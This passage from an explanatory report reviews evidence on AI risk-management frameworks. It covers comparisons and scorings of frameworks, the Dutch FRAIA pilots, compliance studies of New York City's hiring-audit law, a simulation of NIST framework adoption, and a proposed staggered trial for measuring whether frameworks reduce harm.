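The easier tests are worth doing because a framework that leaves out discrimination is unlikely to reduce it. But a bank could complete every form on time and still discriminate against the same applicants.

Researchers have done least on consistency, which they have apparently not tested for the social harms of a whole AI system.

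### Coverage and quality on paper

*Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison, shows how thin many frameworks were a few years ago. It covers 16 frameworks from governments, companies and other organisations, chosen from a November 2022 search for frameworks already in use. They include a draft of NIST's framework, Canada's questionnaire for automated decisions and a template from Microsoft.

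Five of the 16 gave specific measures for reducing risk, seven mentioned risk reduction only in passing and four did not mention it. Five listed contestability, people's ability to challenge a decision, among their principles. Only two addressed residual risk or new risks that controls might create, both briefly.

These counts no longer describe an organisation's options, because NIST published its final version, with entries on appeals and residual risk, two months after the search. But one observation by Xia and colleagues still matters, which is that the 13 frameworks that set out a definite procedure all relied on questionnaires, so their results depended on the judgement of whoever filled them in.

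A later study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the documents in which 12 AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The researchers, who work for SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

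The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion. The answer was 54 per cent overall, with large differences between areas:

| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

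Governance had the widest gap, perhaps because companies can borrow practices from other industries. Banks already know how to appoint a chief risk officer, for example, but nobody has decades of experience in estimating the risk from a frontier model. Yet the median score for having such an officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks outside a fixed list, and all 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

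The scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent therefore does not mean that it controls a third of its risks. The scores also depend on the criteria, which come from a framework that one of the researchers had helped to write. Stelling and colleagues partly make up for this by publishing a quotation and reasons for each of their 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. The scores apply to the versions of the commitments available in 2025.

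### Pilots with real teams

The EU project FAITH, which produced AI_TAF, is trying its method in seven pilots, one each in media, transport, education, underwater drones, wastewater treatment, healthcare and active ageing. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project had assembled more than 50 measures and indicators of trustworthiness by June 2025. People from all seven pilots had tried the method in workshops and dry runs, and the developers had used their comments to improve the tools.

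That is early evidence about usability. CORDIS's *Fostering Artificial Intelligence Trust for Humans towards the optimization of trustworthiness* lists plans, requirements and an interim report on legal and ethical effects, but no results from the pilots. The final data management plan is due in month 48 (December 2027), so results may still come. It would be useful to know whether staff at a school and a wastewater plant can both complete the same assessment, and more useful to know whether it led either group to find a harm they had missed.

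The Netherlands has more experience with a different tool, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry in 2021. Staff from different professions meet to discuss why they want an algorithm, what data and model it uses, how they will use its output, and which rights it could affect. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 pilot projects, each with an outside facilitator. Most were at municipalities, and the others were at bodies such as the tax administration and the education inspectorate.

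Participants who had doubted the tool's value were pleasantly surprised. They liked hearing why colleagues in other roles had made particular choices, and said they better understood why rights were worth discussing. They also found the process slow, had trouble getting everyone together, and often didn't know when an answer was good enough. Some worried that teams would treat the questions as a formality.

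The organisers also had trouble finding participants. They first invited only municipalities, but too few applied, and opening the pilots to other public bodies did not solve the problem. Some organisations had no staff to spare, and others could not tell whether their software counted as an algorithm or affected anyone's rights. Such obstacles can keep a tool from being used even if nearly everyone who tries it likes it.

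The favourable comments come from volunteers and were reported by people with a stake in the tool. Utrecht University designed FRAIA, ran about half the pilots and helped to write the evaluation. *FRAIA in action* discloses these roles, and *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), a journal article about the same projects, discloses that its authors' employer was commissioned to facilitate them.

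A second evaluation looked at what teams had written. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), from the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, conducted it for the same ministry. Of the dozens of organisations invited to take part, five supplied a total of ten completed assessments. The researchers rated the answers to all 57 questions in each assessment, 570 answers in total, as complete, adequate or incomplete.

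In four assessments, nearly all the answers were full and reasoned. The other six had many answers that were incomplete or did not address the question, and some answers were just a few keywords. The organisations also supplied six privacy assessments, all at least reasonably well done. Practice may explain the difference, since European law has required privacy assessments in some cases for years.

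The two Dutch evaluations are easy to reconcile, because a useful discussion can still be poorly recorded. In interviews, every organisation told Blijden and colleagues that FRAIA had started discussions of ethics that had previously happened less often or not at all. But the written answers too often took the organisation's point of view instead of that of the people the algorithm might affect. The form's design may contribute, because only seven of its 57 questions are in the part on human rights. The researchers recommended shortening the form and shifting its focus to that part.

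Their sample probably makes the tool look better than it is, because an organisation embarrassed by its assessment is less likely to send it in. The researchers rated whether each answer fitted the question and whether the document was consistent, but they could not check whether the answers were true. A team that argued clearly and well that its model was fair would have scored well even if the model was biased. The ministry has since published a new version of FRAIA, which these findings do not cover.

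### Compliance with New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 offers a rare chance to see the effects of making one part of risk management compulsory. According to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, New York City employers may not use certain automated hiring tools without a bias audit and notices to candidates. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary.

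The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 complies with the law.

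In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices from 13 (about 3 per cent).

The 95 per cent of employers without a published audit may not all have broken the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other evidence. The employer judges whether any of these applies, so two companies with identical software can have different duties. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may have done an audit and kept it private. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the study calls this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate because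 nobody has a list of the employers the law covers.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, then examined the audits themselves. The city keeps no central collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for them. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports.

In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the students' earlier finding that nearly all the ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues note that the students' study covered 386 ratios in 13 reports, about 30 per report, and that 96 per cent were above 0.8. If the remaining 4 per cent were spread evenly, each report would have about one low ratio.

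Missing data make even the good ratios hard to trust. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculations left those people out. To see how much this could matter, the researchers worked out the lowest and highest selection rate that each group could have:

selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

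Suppose the example above included 20 more applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 40 of 120 women, and the impact ratio falls to 0.67. If all 20 were women and the tool selected them, it selected 60 of 120, and the ratio rises to 1. Not knowing the sex of 20 of the 220 applicants is therefore enough to leave it unclear whether there is a serious disparity or none at all.

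When the researchers applied this method to the published audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes that the people with missing data all belong to one group, which will rarely be true. Under the milder assumption that they resemble the other applicants, the figure was 28 per cent.

Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The law lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real cases, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. In at least one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores will look fair across groups even if the tool discriminates against real applicants. An employer may also publish an audit that relies on other employers' data, even if its pass mark differs from theirs.

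*Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's account of an audit by the New York State Comptroller, describes failures in the city's own enforcement. The audit covered the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents.

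The department relied on complaints to find offenders, but complaints were unlikely to reach it. The state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls never got through to the department. DLA Piper adds that the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

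None of these figures shows whether hiring has become fairer. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. They have no figures for the employers that publish nothing, and no law makes employers report how biased their human recruiters are.

### Whether a framework changes decisions

To show that a framework changed a decision, somebody has to record what the organisation would otherwise have done. One simple method would be for each team to write down its plan before the assessment, including whether it will launch the system and with which controls, and give the plan to an outsider in a sealed envelope. Comparing the plan with the final decision would show what had changed. Some plans would have changed without the assessment, so a comparison with teams that did no assessment would be better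 evidence.

In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) studied the question by simulation. They gave the language model GPT-5.5 the text of NIST's framework and asked it to play one of four employees of a lender: a senior executive, a line executive, a middle manager or the owner of the AI system. The lender used either a conventional model that scores applicants or a language-model assistant that helps staff assess them.

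Each simulated employee faced one of three problems: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity against a protected group, or staff who had gradually come to rely too much on the system. A language model scored the 120 responses, five from each of the 24 combinations.

One score measured how well the framework's guidance was passed on across the organisation. Each response was marked on whether it turned the guidance into work suited to the role, made clear who was responsible, gave people at other levels something they could use, and reached someone with the authority to act. The lowest of the four marks became the score. All 120 responses got full marks for the first two, so any differences in score came from the last two.

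| Simulated role | Responses that carried the guidance well |
|---|---|
| Senior executive | 30 of 30 |
| Line executive | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

The scoring model rated 22 of these 57 strong responses as plausibly reducing risk, 17 for the conventional model and only five for the assistant. In the scenario where staff relied too much on the assistant, none of the 20 responses passed. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that a conventional model has obvious settings to adjust, such as the score at which it refuses an applicant, while the risk from an assistant is spread through people's habits, so it is harder to know what to correct.

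This is plausible, and it fits the lending example, where an officer can see that 40 files a day is too many but cannot change the target. However, no employee took part and no real lender made a decision. The study tests what a language model can do with the framework's text, so its percentages do not estimate what happens in organisations. Simons and Broniatowski say they were not trying to predict how real people would behave.

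The scoring also built in some of the results. It rewarded responses that reached someone with authority, which is easier for an executive. A response could count as reducing risk only if it had first created what the researchers call governance value, so none could reduce risk without it. Every simulated employee had NIST's framework, so there was no comparison group to show whether the framework improved any of the 120 responses. The researchers propose repeating the exercise with real teams, which would be more informative if half the teams had no framework.

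### Why evidence of less harm is rare

Comparing organisations that use a framework with those that don't may not show whether it reduces harm, because those that volunteer are probably more careful, or richer, to begin with. A bank that adopts NIST's framework may also have better-trained officers, so its applicants might have fared better even without it. Comparing the same bank before and after adoption can also mislead, because the provider may have updated the model in the same month.

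Grave harms are also rare, which makes it hard to measure whether a framework reduces them. If a framework cut the share of claimants who lose their home through a wrongly stopped payment from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to detect the change reliably, according to the sample-size formula for monitoring. They would need only 1,060 in each group to distinguish a rate of 8 per cent from one of 5 per cent. Researchers can therefore measure common, moderate harms much more easily than the rare disasters that frameworks are often meant to prevent.

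Recorded incidents are a poor substitute because, like the bank's appeals, they can rise when reporting gets easier. Suppose a framework leads an office to fix some faults and open a complaints line. Before the changes, the office harmed 100 people a year, and 10 of them reported it. Now it harms 60 a year, and 30 report it. Recorded cases have tripled, although the number of people harmed has fallen by 40 per cent.

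Policymakers cannot always wait for better evidence. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. This dilemma is a reason to introduce frameworks in ways that let researchers measure their effects.

### Paperwork, legitimacy and accountability

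Critics argue that frameworks mainly produce documents that make an organisation look responsible without changing what it does. Simons and Broniatowski describe how this could happen. Meetings, dashboards and policies are the easiest parts of a framework to adopt and the easiest to see. Slowing a launch or redesigning people's work costs far more, so an organisation may stop before doing either, leaving a framework that is "formally present, operationally weak, and easy to abandon".

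Some claims made about New York's audits would have misled job seekers who read them. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that said tools had "passed" its standards even when it had no demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool. A vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening was free of bias, though the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

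A document can be useful later, even if it changes nothing at the time. The state auditors could find 17 potential problems only because companies had published their audits. Gerchick and colleagues could show how much data was missing because the law required auditors to report it. In Amsterdam, journalists could check the city's claims about its welfare model against the city's own test results.

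Written commitments can also have legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues point out that under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework. It is still unclear what would count as a violation, and vague wording makes one harder to prove. For example, if a company says only that it "may consider" pausing development above a stated threshold, it can hardly violate that commitment by continuing.

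So the reply holds only if a document is specific, outsiders can get it, and someone with power reads it. New York's law often failed on all three. Some employers posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results disappeared unless a researcher had saved a copy. A central archive would prevent this at little cost.

Accountability also gives people a reason not to write things down. An employer that publishes no audit risks a penalty of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. *Null Compliance* notes that a discrimination case can cost much more, and that a published audit could help plaintiffs bring one. An employer that expects a bad result may therefore prefer not to run the audit.

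The Dutch pilots had a milder form of the same problem. Straatman and colleagues want FRAIA to be a frank discussion and warn against using it as a review tool, but a discussion with no public record does little for the people affected. They mention a shorter version of the document for accountability as a possible compromise. The team could keep its working notes private and publish the decision, the reasons, the error rates for each group and the objections it rejected. The discussion would still lose some frankness, but the public would get the information it most needs.

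### A design for a stronger test

A government could learn much more by introducing a framework in stages. Suppose 60 municipal benefits offices use similar fraud models and none yet follows a framework. All of them carry on as usual for six months while researchers collect figures. The researchers then choose 20 offices at random to adopt the framework first, and another 20 adopt it every six months.

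| Offices | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Usual practice | Framework | Framework | Framework |
| Group 2 | Usual practice | Usual practice | Framework | Framework |
| Group 3 | Usual practice | Usual practice | Usual practice | Framework |

Every office eventually gets the framework, which makes the plan easier to accept than one that leaves some offices out. The lottery prevents the most enthusiastic offices from going first.

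Before the draw, the researchers publish the outcomes they will measure and how they will analyse them, so nobody can pick a flattering result afterwards. The main outcome could be the share of honest claimants whom the office wrongly flags. Others could be the gap between groups, how many days people go without money, and the cost to each office. Reviewers from outside the offices re-examine a random sample of claims without knowing which offices have started.

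Suppose wrongful flags in group 1 fall from 8 to 5 per cent of honest claimants after it starts. In the same months they fall from 8 to 7 per cent in the other offices, perhaps because all of them received better data. A simple comparison of before and after would credit the framework with three percentage points. Subtracting the change in the other offices leaves two:

(8 − 5) − (8 − 7) = 2 percentage points

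The number of offices matters more than the number of claims. People at the same office share its managers and habits, so 200 claimants from one office provide less information than 200 from all over the country. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required sample by a "design effect":

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of people sampled at each office and *ρ* measures how similar outcomes are among people at the same office. With 200 people per office and a *ρ* of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about 5. To detect a difference between 8 and 5 per cent, the researchers would need about 5,300 people on each side instead of 1,060, or 27 offices per side. Sampling 400 people at each office would double the work at each one but reduce the number of offices only to 24 per side. A comparison of 20 offices with 40, as in months 7 to 12, is about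 as powerful as one of 27 with 27. Detecting a difference of only two points would take more offices, or the figures from all four periods.

The same trial could include the easier tests. Two people could score each system separately, outsiders could rate the completed documents, and each team could seal its plan beforehand. If harm did not fall, the researchers could then see whether staff had ignored the framework, filled it in badly, or used it well and been overruled by a manager.

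Offices that share a provider complicate the comparison. If one office finds a fault and the provider corrects the model for all its customers, every office improves, and the comparison would show no effect even though the framework had worked. The researchers could randomly assign providers instead of offices, but few countries have enough providers. Otherwise, they could at least log every correction and where it came from.

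The law also limits what governments can test. Once Article 27 of the AI Act applies, researchers cannot ask most public bodies in the EU to use a high-risk system without an assessment. They could still compare two ways of doing the assessment, such as a short questionnaire that staff fill in alone and a longer process in which claimants take part. An office could then judge whether the longer process protects claimants well enough to justify the extra time, though the comparison would not show how much an assessment helps compared with none.
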